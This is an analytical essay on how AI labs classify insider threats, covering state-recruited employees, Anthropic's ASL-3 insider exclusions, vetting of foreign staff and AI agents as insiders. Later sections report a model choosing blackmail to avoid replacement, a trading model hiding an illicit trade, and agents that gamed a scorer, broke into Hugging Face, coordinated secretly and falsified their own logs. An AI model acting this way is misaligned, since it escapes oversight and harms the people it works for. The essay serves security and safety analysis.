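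The lab can investigate that last question by experiment. Five insiders and five controls make 25 combinations. The security team could rehearse many of them, though not those that involve vetting, and record which controls stopped which simulated insider. Two insiders would count as similar if the same controls stopped both, just as samples from the same hacking group counted as similar at FireEye. After enough rehearsals, the lab could use the results to choose weights for the attributes of insiders it hasn't yet tested.

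## Whether an insider working for a state is a separate class

In the previous example, two of the five insiders, researcher B and bribed technician D, worked for a state. They were in the same group when insiders were grouped by sponsor but not when they were grouped by controls. The choice of grouping matters outside the security team because labs publish policies that name the attackers they intend to withstand. A promise to stop insiders covers a state's recruit if the lab counts that person as an ordinary insider, but it may not if the lab counts the recruit as part of a state operation.

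### Three ways to classify a recruited insider

A lab can class an insider working for a state with its other insiders, on the grounds that access determines what any of them can do. An intelligence agency may pay a researcher more than a start-up would, but a limit on outgoing data slows theft for either one equally. In its recommendations on frontier model security, Anthropic favours a design in which nobody has permanent access to critical systems, and anyone who needs access must ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. It recommends this design as a defence against both insiders and the most advanced outside attackers. A coworker can stop a theft by refusing a suspicious request, without knowing who is behind it.

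Others would class the recruit with state operations because the sponsor can supply what the employee lacks. An intelligence agency can write malicious firmware and give it on a drive to a technician who only knows how to replace disks. Its hackers can attack from outside while the technician tells them which alarms went off. It can also wait for years, or recruit a second employee if an action needs two approvals. On this view, the adversary is the whole operation, and the employee is one of its tools. RAND's scale treats an administrator bribed by a large intelligence agency this way.

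A third option is to treat sponsorship as an attribute that any insider may have. The analyst starts with a scenario based on access and then adds what a sponsor might contribute, such as money, training, tools, outside hackers or time. The lab writes a separate scenario only if one of these would defeat a control. For B, who would copy files over the network, a sponsor's help might change little. For D, who would steal a disk, it could make the disk's contents readable. The analyst can also record the sponsor as unknown, which will usually be accurate.

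This option takes more work. With six jobs and five kinds of support, each present or absent, there are 192 combinations (6 × 2⁵). Most of them would need no new control, but somebody has to check each one. The support can also change during an operation, so an employee who offers a state some files in January may have professional tools by June.

### What Anthropic excluded in May 2025

Treating insiders who work for a state as a separate class can affect which threats a company commits to defend against. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required stronger protection for more capable models. Its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard covered models that could, for example, significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic committed to being "highly protected" against most attackers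 trying to steal these models' weights, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and its own employees. This commitment excluded state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, whether through new hacking methods or a compromised insider.

A footnote narrowed the promise about employees. Anthropic would have robust controls against "basic insider risk", which it defined as risk from insiders without access to systems that process model weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who had such access or could request it for a limited time, and "state-compromised" insiders:

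| | No access to systems that process weights | Has access or can request it |
|---|---|---|
| **No state sponsor** | Covered | Excluded |
| **State sponsor** | Excluded | Excluded |

Whether an insider counts as basic or sophisticated depends only on access, not skill, so even a careless engineer with a login to the right servers would be a sophisticated insider. The two definitions overlap, because someone who could request access but hasn't done so fits both.

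State sponsorship changes whether Anthropic excludes an insider only in the left column of the table, because it would exclude those in the right column anyway. This is defensible, since a state's help matters most to an employee who can't reach the weights alone.

The previous version of the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's change log (2026). Anthropic calls the amendment a minor revision. However, the new wording also excludes a researcher who copies the weights on behalf of a start-up, whom the old wording covered.

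Anthropic gave two reasons, reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). For weapons, its main concern was large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's restrictions on almost any subject, was more likely to cause this than theft, and that the few employees capable of theft didn't add much to the risk. For models that could automate AI research, it worried mainly about sabotage by the models themselves, which doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

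The first reason depends on what the thief does with the weights. An employee who sold them to one buyer would give few people access to the model, but one who posted them online would give access to everyone, and Anthropic couldn't withdraw the files the way it could fix a jailbreak. The number of possible thieves therefore matters less than how likely one of them is to publish the weights. Anthropic's argument is stronger when the thief works for a state, since an intelligence agency would probably keep the weights to itself.

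The exclusion also affected whether Anthropic could keep developing and deploying models. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had committed to pausing both if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. A narrower standard was easier to meet. Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic described applying the standard as a precaution because it had not established that the model needed it. One critic thought the timing suggested that Anthropic couldn't meet the earlier wording. That is possible, but a company might also review a standard just before using it for the first time.

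Anthropic's non-binding plans for ASL-3, published in October 2024, included an insider threat programme, approval by more than one person for access to weights, simulated insider attacks and fake model weights to catch thieves. All of these would apply to anyone with access to the weights, including the insiders excluded from the standard, but Anthropic didn't promise that the controls would work against those insiders.

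### The LessWrong dispute

While version 2.2 was in force, Oliver Habryka argued in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, that the company was probably breaking its own policy. He noted that Anthropic's models run on other companies' machines, so its weights are at most as secure as those companies keep them. A senior executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could give a corporate espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the servers. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, but Habryka doubted that it could withstand one with this access.

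He thought the attack was unlikely, with about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. Another participant thought the chance was close to zero, because the theft would be a crime that could permanently damage the company.

An Anthropic employee replied that the policy did not cover this attack. He argued that people at a cloud company who have authorised access to the machines are insiders, and that those who can reach the weights are sophisticated insiders. He cited CISA's definition of an insider, which includes vendors. He also thought it reasonable to treat everyone with authorised access as one group, because they are all hard to defend against for similar reasons and the companies already have an interest in keeping the group small and vetted.

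Habryka answered that he had discussed the policy with between five and 15 people and none had read it this way. Most had taken "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. He estimated that the employee's reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, compared with the 50 to 100 that he and others had expected. He also thought the reading had an absurd consequence: if Anthropic sent unencrypted weights to the head of a rival company and the rival misused them, the policy would treat this as the act of an insider.

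Both readings have some support in the text. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", which favours Habryka's reading, and Anthropic separately committed to documenting how models in a partner's environment would meet the same criteria. But the footnote defines the two kinds of insider by their access to systems, without mentioning who employs them. An executive is hard to classify even under the broad reading, because someone who has never logged in to a server may still be able to order a technician to open it.

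The exchange couldn't settle whether Anthropic met the standard, because outsiders don't know how the cloud companies restrict their own staff or how Anthropic protects weights on those companies' machines. Habryka and the employee did agree on some things. Habryka said it could be reasonable not to defend against the largest American competitors, provided the policy made this clear. The employee said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the wording.

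### The wording in newer policies and laws

Anthropic replaced the whole policy in February 2026. In the July version, it separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. For models that could automate the work of large research teams, it recommends that developers show that even "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access", including the chief executive, would gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. This is the strictest form of the access view, since the same standard applies whoever the insider works for.

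Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations alone. Its own plan for such models is to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders. For models at the lower weapons threshold, it promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. After its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, it announced in August 2026 that it would further reduce the number of human and automated accounts that can reach weights or customer data, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

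In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, identifies security for model weights as one element of the policies of 12 companies. The policies include version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, both from 2025. OpenAI's safeguards include limiting access to what a job requires and dividing sensitive duties between people. These controls restrict employees regardless of any outside sponsor, but an outsider can't tell from them which insiders OpenAI expects to stop.

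Google DeepMind refers to RAND's levels instead. It recommends protection roughly equivalent to SL2 for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insiders, SL3 does, and controls against planted employees start at SL4. The standard for one model could therefore cover a recruited researcher while the standard for another does not.

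The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security chapter requires signatories to specify the attackers they intend to withstand, which must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". Signatories must include insiders whoever they work for, but have more freedom to decide which states they expect to face. A company that counted insiders recruited by a state as "other expected threat actors" instead of "insider threats" could weaken a duty that seems to cover them. The code also lists background checks for employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights.

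California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". This wording also makes no distinction based on whether an insider works for a state. The law covers tampering as well as theft, whereas the ASL-3 standard addressed theft, but developers largely decide how strong the protection should be. Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements, so its duties in California don't depend on the wording of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

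### How insiders come to work for a state

A recruit may resemble an ordinary employee or a trained agent, depending partly on how the relationship with the state began. Two government studies have evidence on this, though neither covers AI labs.

The 2013 Insider Data Collection Study by the UK's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), NPSA's predecessor, analysed more than 120 cases from British public and private organisations. In 76 percent of cases, the insiders acted on their own initiative after joining. In 6 percent, they had taken the job in order to exploit it. The remaining 18 percent includes employees whom an outsider recruited. Most of these insiders weren't spies, so the figures describe insiders in general.

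Katherine Herbig's 2008 report for the US Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, covers 173 Americans who spied or tried to spy between 1947 and 2007. Using public sources, she divided them into volunteers, who offered their services, and recruits, whom someone else approached. Two thirds of those who started after 1990 had volunteered. Friends or relatives drew in some of the recruits, so even recruits were not necessarily chosen by an intelligence officer.

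The two sets of figures can't be combined, because CPNI separately counted people who joined in order to spy, while PERSEREC distinguished volunteers from recruits. The true share of infiltrators may also be higher than 6 percent, because a trained agent is presumably harder to catch than a disgruntled employee. AI labs also differ from the organisations in both studies. Their researchers earn far more than most soldiers and civil servants, which might make them harder to bribe, but nobody has measured this.

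Even so, the studies make it hard to treat every state recruit as a professional agent. A volunteer uses access and skills that came from the employer, and the state helps later, if at all. If insiders at a lab followed the British pattern, a hiring check that caught every infiltrator would stop only about one insider in 17. Repeated checks during employment would have a better chance of catching the others, because most of them hadn't yet done anything wrong when they were hired.

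### The dispute over vetting foreign staff

In June 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to partner with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models. The agencies' help could include "assisting with personnel vetting", according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026).

On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access to them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation, but only for those two models, so the government could still impose the same controls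 on another model or lab.

Just Security argues against excluding foreign staff. It cites an estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, and warns that restrictions would drive such researchers to competitors, especially China. The figure shows how much American labs depend on immigration, but it overstates how many people a ban would affect, because it includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad.

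The alternative it proposes comes from the defence and semiconductor industries. US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Companies manage this with technology control plans, written procedures that specify who may use the technology and under what conditions. Just Security would have labs adapt these plans and match vetting to access:

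| Access | Vetting |
|---|---|
| Most employees | Check of immigration status and government watch lists |
| Can query unreleased models or run weapons or cyber evaluations | Review of contacts with countries of concern |
| Can move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards | Detailed questionnaire, government-style assessment and continuous checks |

This resembles the staff tiers in the draft SL5 standard. A lab's control plan would also need different records from a factory's. An employee can get a model to generate controlled information that was never in a file, so the lab would have to log prompts and responses.

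One argument for stricter vetting is that a lab can reconsider someone it wrongly turned away, but it can't get stolen weights back. For the most capable models, a small chance of theft may therefore outweigh the loss of some good researchers. Another argument is that vetting is one of the few controls that can work before a planted employee has any access, and planted employees are hard to detect later.

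Supporters can add that an employee who was loyal when hired could later be pressured into helping a state. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work, and an authoritarian government can threaten relatives who still live there. An honest researcher might therefore face pressure that most colleagues never would. Supporters can make this argument without believing that foreign staff are less trustworthy, because it concerns exposure to a particular government. It justifies closer checks on some people, and possibly a rule barring them from access to weights, since a lab may have no way to find out whether someone has threatened a relative.

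Private companies also have limited means to investigate. They have no access to intelligence files, and California law restricts the checks they can commission. An employer there that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose the nature of the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the US Senate that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns.

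Just Security accepts this point and suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and give labs only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the state rules for a small number of sensitive jobs. Either change would make serious vetting easier but mistakes harder to correct. For example, an employee might never learn that they lost access because investigators confused them with someone of the same name.

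### What nationality can tell a lab

Suppose, using invented figures, that American labs employ 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 are citizens of one rival state. That state has four insiders at the labs, and three of them are its own citizens. The rate is then 0.3 percent among its citizens and about 0.01 percent among everyone else, so a citizen is 27 times as likely to be working for it. Nationality would be real evidence, but 997 of the 1,000 citizens would be innocent. Excluding them all would still leave one insider in place, and the state could respond by recruiting people with other passports.

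Nobody knows the true figures. PERSEREC's study included only American spies, so the fact that a ban on foreigners would have stopped none of them is little evidence against such a ban. The study found that spies who started after 1990 were more likely than earlier ones to be naturalised citizens and to have ties abroad. Such ties may therefore be a better guide than citizenship to who might spy, although the study can't show how many loyal people have them.

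American rules on military technology already use ties in this way. Under one provision, nationality alone doesn't bar an employee from technical data, and the employer can instead check for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, and business interests. This would catch an American with a secret stake in a foreign company, whom a nationality test would miss. But someone who flies home every year to see their parents also has regular travel and continuing contact. Unless assessors distinguish family visits from meetings with officials, the test could in practice become a nationality test.

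Export law restricts some employees because of their citizenship, whether or not anyone suspects them. Just Security notes that citizens of some partner countries can receive controlled technology without a licence under a general exception, but Chinese citizens cannot, and that the rules on military data set a policy of refusing them licences. The article would therefore bar Chinese citizens from work designed to draw weapons information from a model, but not from working with models in general.

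The legal categories are also a poor guide to whether an insider has a sponsor. The Commerce Department's rules don't count permanent residents as foreign persons, so under the June controls a Chinese citizen with a green card could in principle have kept using Anthropic's models while a Canadian on a work visa could not. A sponsor also doesn't have to recruit its own citizens. The engineer who stole American Superconductor's source code for a Chinese company was a Serb.

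## Whether AI agents belong in the same classes as human insiders

An AI agent can hold the same permissions as the researcher who uses it, though it has no nationality or relatives abroad. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI labs' industry body, gives a working definition of an agent as a system that uses outside tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user. Some agents divide their work among layers of sub-agents. A lab that lets agents write training code or run experiments has granted them access, so they count as insiders if the term covers systems as well as people. It is still disputed whether agents are enough like employees for a lab to use the same scenarios to defend against both.

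### The argument from definitions

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reduces the American definitions of insider risk to two elements, authorised access and harm, and the harm need not be intended. An AI agent with a login meets the first condition, and it can meet the second without anyone having to decide whether software has intentions.

Pistillo and colleagues wrote the memo for the US government on behalf of the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They point out that the Defense Department now runs AI models on classified networks, while most of the rules on insiders still refer to "a person" or "personnel". An agency could therefore monitor every employee who reads a secret file but overlook the agent that summarises it. They think this gap may make agents a greater risk than staff. A lab could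 have the same gap, but it can retrain a model that misbehaves, which an agency that only uses the model usually can't.

The memo's evidence that models can do harm comes from experiments in which they leaked information, sabotaged work, tried to copy their own weights, gained access to restricted tools and lied about what they had done. The memo also concedes that behaviour in a test designed to provoke it may not occur in ordinary use.

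The memo calls the two risks "functionally indistinguishable", which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. Agents fit the definition of an insider, but so do janitors and cluster administrators, and labs need quite different defences against those two groups.

### What personnel security has to offer

In *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define a human insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They say the definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". Martin used to run Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, and Mercer researches AI at the Alan Turing Institute.

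Human insider cases can be described by five variables: how deliberate the harm was, how far an outsider directed it, how well the insider hid it, when the insider became inclined to do it, and how much access they had. All five can also describe an AI agent. For example, a model may already have a harmful tendency when a company installs it, or it may acquire one later from new data, an attacker's instructions or years of well-meaning edits to its prompts. Both employees and agents can also accumulate access. Employees who change roles often keep their old permissions, and an agent might persuade a manager to grant it new ones by claiming that it can't finish a task without them.

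Martin and Mercer add three variables on which people and AI differ more: psychological or technical vulnerability, the ability to act on physical objects, and accountability. They then look for counterparts to the checks that employers make before and after trusting someone:

| Check on a person | Possible counterpart for an AI system |
|---|---|
| CV | A model card, which describes a model's purpose and test results |
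| Criminal record | A register of past wrongdoing, kept by a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute |
| Nationality and education | Where developers designed and trained the system |
| Associates and debts | The training data, and the values that later training added |
| Psychological assessment | Tests of honesty, moral judgement and stable "personality" traits |
| Monitoring, and reports from colleagues | Monitoring of activity, and checks by models from other vendors |

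None of the pre-hiring checks transfers directly to AI agents, and Martin and Mercer don't claim that any does. Attempts to measure the personality of language models have had mixed results. Martin and Mercer also admit that many personnel security practices rest on limited evidence even for people, so a lab that applies them to AI agents could be adopting measures that never worked very well.

Deterrence changes most when the insider is an AI agent instead of a person. Employers discourage would-be thieves by making them think they will be caught. Martin and Mercer suggest aiming the same message at outsiders who might tamper with an agent, instead of at the agent.

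### Where agents differ from employees

*The New Insider* (Sarig, 2026), a blog post for the security vendor Pillar Security, argues that companies could manage human insiders because each person had one identity, worked at human speed, faced personal consequences and behaved predictably, and that none of this holds for agents. The claim about predictability is doubtful, since employers have never been good at predicting which employee will steal, but the other three differences affect particular controls.

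A lab can run thousands of copies of one model, and they may all have the same flaw. Suppose two engineers review every change to the training code, and each misses 10 percent of harmful changes. If their mistakes are independent, about 1 percent of harmful changes will get past both. If two copies of one model do the reviewing and miss the same changes, the figure stays at 10 percent. Two-person approval depends on the reviewers being different, which a lab gets almost automatically with people but has to arrange with agents. Using models from different vendors would help, provided they don't share weaknesses.

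Copying also makes it harder to say whether the insider is the model or each running agent. A lab would vet a model once, because the result should apply to every copy, but it would set permissions for each running agent. If the model is in use on 500 tasks, the lab has 500 accounts to monitor.

AI agents can act faster than people, which weakens controls that rely on a human response. A manager might notice a researcher's odd requests over several weeks, but an agent could make as many in an afternoon. Physical limits on data transfer are less affected. If two terabytes take nearly four and a half hours to leave the cluster, an agent can't send them any faster than a person can.

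An agent also has no career, salary or freedom to lose. An administrator considering a bribe may decide that it isn't worth the risk of prison. A lab can shut an agent down or retrain the model, but there is little reason to expect that threat to deter an agent as the risk of prison would deter a person. In one test that Martin and Mercer describe, a model that had to choose between blackmailing its user and accepting its replacement chose blackmail.

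The defender's main advantage with AI agents is repeated testing. In one night, a lab can present a model with 3,000 staged opportunities to steal, which would be impossible with a job applicant. If the model behaves well every time, the lab can be about 95 percent confident that the model's failure rate in such situations is below 0.1 percent (the usual approximation is 3 divided by the number of tests). That rate may still be too high, because a model that failed 0.1 percent of the time and faced 100,000 similar opportunities a month would misuse about 100 of them.

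The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), in a response to a NIST consultation on agents, warns that an agent able to recognise a test might behave well only until the test ends. In that case, more tests would make the lab more confident without making it safer. The institute recommends treating an agent's steady accumulation of credentials and knowledge about the organisation as a warning sign, even if the agent has done nothing wrong.

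### Evidence from staged tests

Early evidence about AI insiders came mostly from fictional workplaces. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study of how language models could become insider threats, as some of their evidence that a model might blackmail the people who run it. Martin and Mercer are more cautious about such results and call the blackmail test they describe contrived, because it gave the model a goal resembling survival and no ethical way to pursue it. They still take it as a sign that models can reason unethically under those conditions.

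Martin and Mercer discuss another experiment, in which a model trading shares received an inside tip. It acted on the tip although it knew the company disapproved, then hid the real reason for the trade from its manager. A human trader who did this would plainly be a malicious insider. Martin and Mercer think the model may simply have pursued its instructed goal of making money, without giving the company's disapproval the weight a person would.

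The two explanations have much the same implications for a lab's defences. A monitor that relies on an agent's own account will miss a concealed trade whether the agent hid it because of a badly chosen goal or a hidden aim. The explanation matters more afterwards, because the lab can rewrite a bad instruction much more easily than it can find and remove a hidden aim.

Staged tests show what a model can do in a situation designed to tempt it, but not how often such situations arise at a lab. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came closer to answering this by examining agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it was plausible that those agents could launch a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate on their own without any human knowing, and that they had a motive to do so. This was a judgement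 about what could happen, but within months there was a real case to study.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI let two METR employees and a colleague from the research organisation Redwood Research spend six days at its offices investigating. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

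OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Roughly 700 later joined the attack.

Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they were apparently looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. No one had bribed them, and they had no grievance. Of the ten motivations in Intel's list of attackers, "unpredictable" is probably the closest fit. The agents whose reasoning METR examined recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, so it is hard to call them careless.

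The agents' organisation looked more like that of human insiders. One agent took on the role of coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. METR sampled the records of 30 agents and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator, sometimes through other agents. Some agents ran experiments to gather information for the group, even though doing so could make them fail their own tasks. CERT's "Ambitious Leaders" also recruited colleagues and divided up the work, but none of them assembled hundreds of accomplices in three days, as happened here.

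Less than a year before the intrusion, Martin and Mercer wrote that AI systems generally interacted with people and not with each other, except in teams that humans had set up. The intrusion made that description outdated and made it unsafe to assess agents one at a time. If one agent can read a file and another can send it out, a lab has to assume that they may combine their access, even if it has tried to separate them.

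The case only partly supports the idea that copies fail together. Hundreds of agents joined the same attack, but about 500 of those exchanging messages did not, and at least one declined because it judged the activity malicious. The agents also ran on more than one model. Redwood Research estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of these models, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. A flaw in one model may therefore matter less than a situation that gives many agents the same problem and a way to discuss it.

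Agents also interfered with monitoring. They researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. A dishonest administrator might also alter logs to deceive a check, but the agents were trying to deceive one that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't put in place.

METR's account has limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, although METR says that no redactions were important to its conclusions except those noted in the report. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material because there was so much of it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. They looked mostly at a single week, but according to Redwood Research, agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the compromise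 of OpenAI's own systems continued after that week.

These agents were taking a hacking test, so they already had tools and instructions for breaking into software. An agent that tidies up documentation might react differently to an impossible task. The incident shows that agents can coordinate on a large scale without anyone planning it, but one incident can't show how likely this is in everyday work.

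### How standards and reporting guides classify agents

In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues call misaligned or compromised AI models, which might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the lab, "a distinct form of insider threat". They say defences against such models overlap substantially with defences against states, and the first version of the standard contains no measures specifically for misaligned AI.

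Grouping AI agents with human insiders is plausible for theft. A physical limit on outgoing data restricts a model trying to send out its own weights just as it restricts a spy. The standard also requires experiments run by AI models to take place outside the Weight Enclaves, and allows only tested and signed code inside them. But its personnel requirements, such as interviews, confidentiality agreements and rules for former employees, have no obvious use against AI agents.

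In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide for IAPS, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) explicitly separate AI agents from human insiders. They ask labs to report on two threats from models in internal use. "Autonomous AI misbehavior" covers models that act harmfully on their own initiative. "Insider threats" covers employees and contractors who misuse, steal or alter a model, including those who use a version without the normal refusals to help plan an attack.

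Delaney and colleagues analyse threats from employees and AI models in the same way. A lab has to consider whether either has the means, motive and opportunity to do harm, and both can cause the same three outcomes: sabotage of AI research, direct catastrophic misuse and theft of weights. The evidence differs most for motive. For employees, Delaney and colleagues want summaries of background checks and security violations. For models, they want results from tests that appear to offer an unwatched chance to misbehave, records of models cheating on tasks, and studies of the models' internal workings.

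Misbehaviour by one company's AI model can also be evidence about another company's models. Delaney and colleagues ask a lab to explain why serious misbehaviour by a rival's model wouldn't occur in its own, since the likely causes aren't specific to one company's training methods. A lab wouldn't be asked for a similar explanation about its engineers if an employee at another company stole from that company.

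Delaney and colleagues separate human insiders from AI misbehaviour because details of how a lab vets and monitors staff could help a malicious employee. They would send that part of the report to regulators in confidence and publish a summary of the part on AI misbehaviour. They also acknowledge that a misbehaving model might read what a lab publishes, which weakens the reason for the separation.

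The guide leaves out honest mistakes, such as faulty code from a model that can't do the task, but Pistillo and colleagues include errors that expose secret information. A lab that used only the guide could miss AI agents that cause harm by accident, as a careless employee might.

The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, groups models and people together. Delaney and colleagues point out that the insider threats the Code requires companies to guard against include models that commit sabotage or copy themselves out of the company's systems. A company could satisfy both documents by keeping one list of insiders and reporting on models and people separately.

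Mixed cases are harder to classify. If a researcher tells an agent to copy a checkpoint to a personal server, the researcher is the insider and the agent is a tool. If a stranger hides the same instruction in a web page that the agent reads, the agent is closer to a compromised account. If the agent copies the checkpoint because this helps it finish a task, the agent is the insider. All three cases could leave the same entry in the access log, so the lab would need the agent's instructions and working notes to tell them apart.

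### Agents and people compared

The attributes that analysts use for human insiders fit agents unevenly:

| Attribute | Human insider | AI agent | How well the analogy holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Differs from person to person and changes slowly | Similar in every copy, and can jump when the lab installs a new model | Partly |
| Motive | Money, grievance, belief or pressure | Effects of training, instructions or an unachievable goal | Poorly |
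| Access | Permissions, plus whatever accomplices can reach | The same, but with far more possible accomplices | Well for one agent, less well for a group |
| Harm | Theft, sabotage, hidden changes, unauthorised use | The same | Well |
| Controls | Access limits, vetting, monitoring, penalties | Access limits, testing, monitoring, shutdown | Well for access limits, poorly for penalties |

RAND's scale is hard to apply to the first row because it measures an operation partly by the number of people, with ten at OC3 and 100 at OC4. Seven hundred agents are more than either, but nobody knows how many professionals they are equivalent to, and a lab can change the number of agents on a project in minutes.

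Access remains a useful way to classify AI agents as long as the lab knows which models it is running. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of internal models, recommends an inventory that includes models built for internal work, those without safeguards and those that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. It also recommends assessing each model's capabilities, its access to internal systems and the damage it could do as an insider. The deliberately misaligned models have no human equivalent, because employers don't knowingly hire saboteurs in order to study them.

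An existing scenario may be enough for a single agent. For example, an agent might be able to read weights and change training code, like researchers A and B in the earlier example. Three controls would work against it: export limits, access trimming and testing before use. Its control overlap is 2/3 with A and 1/2 with B, so it would join their group at a cut-off of 1/2. The security team could rehearse theft over the network once with a researcher's account and once with an agent's.

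A coordinated group of agents probably needs its own scenario, because few of the defenses it requires would be a priority against a researcher who plans to leave for a start-up. Limits on one account do little if hundreds of agents can pool their access, and a second approval adds little protection if it comes from another member of the group. The lab would have to control how agents communicate, keep records that the agents can't alter, have people or a separate model make the final decision on important changes, and be able to stop every copy at once.
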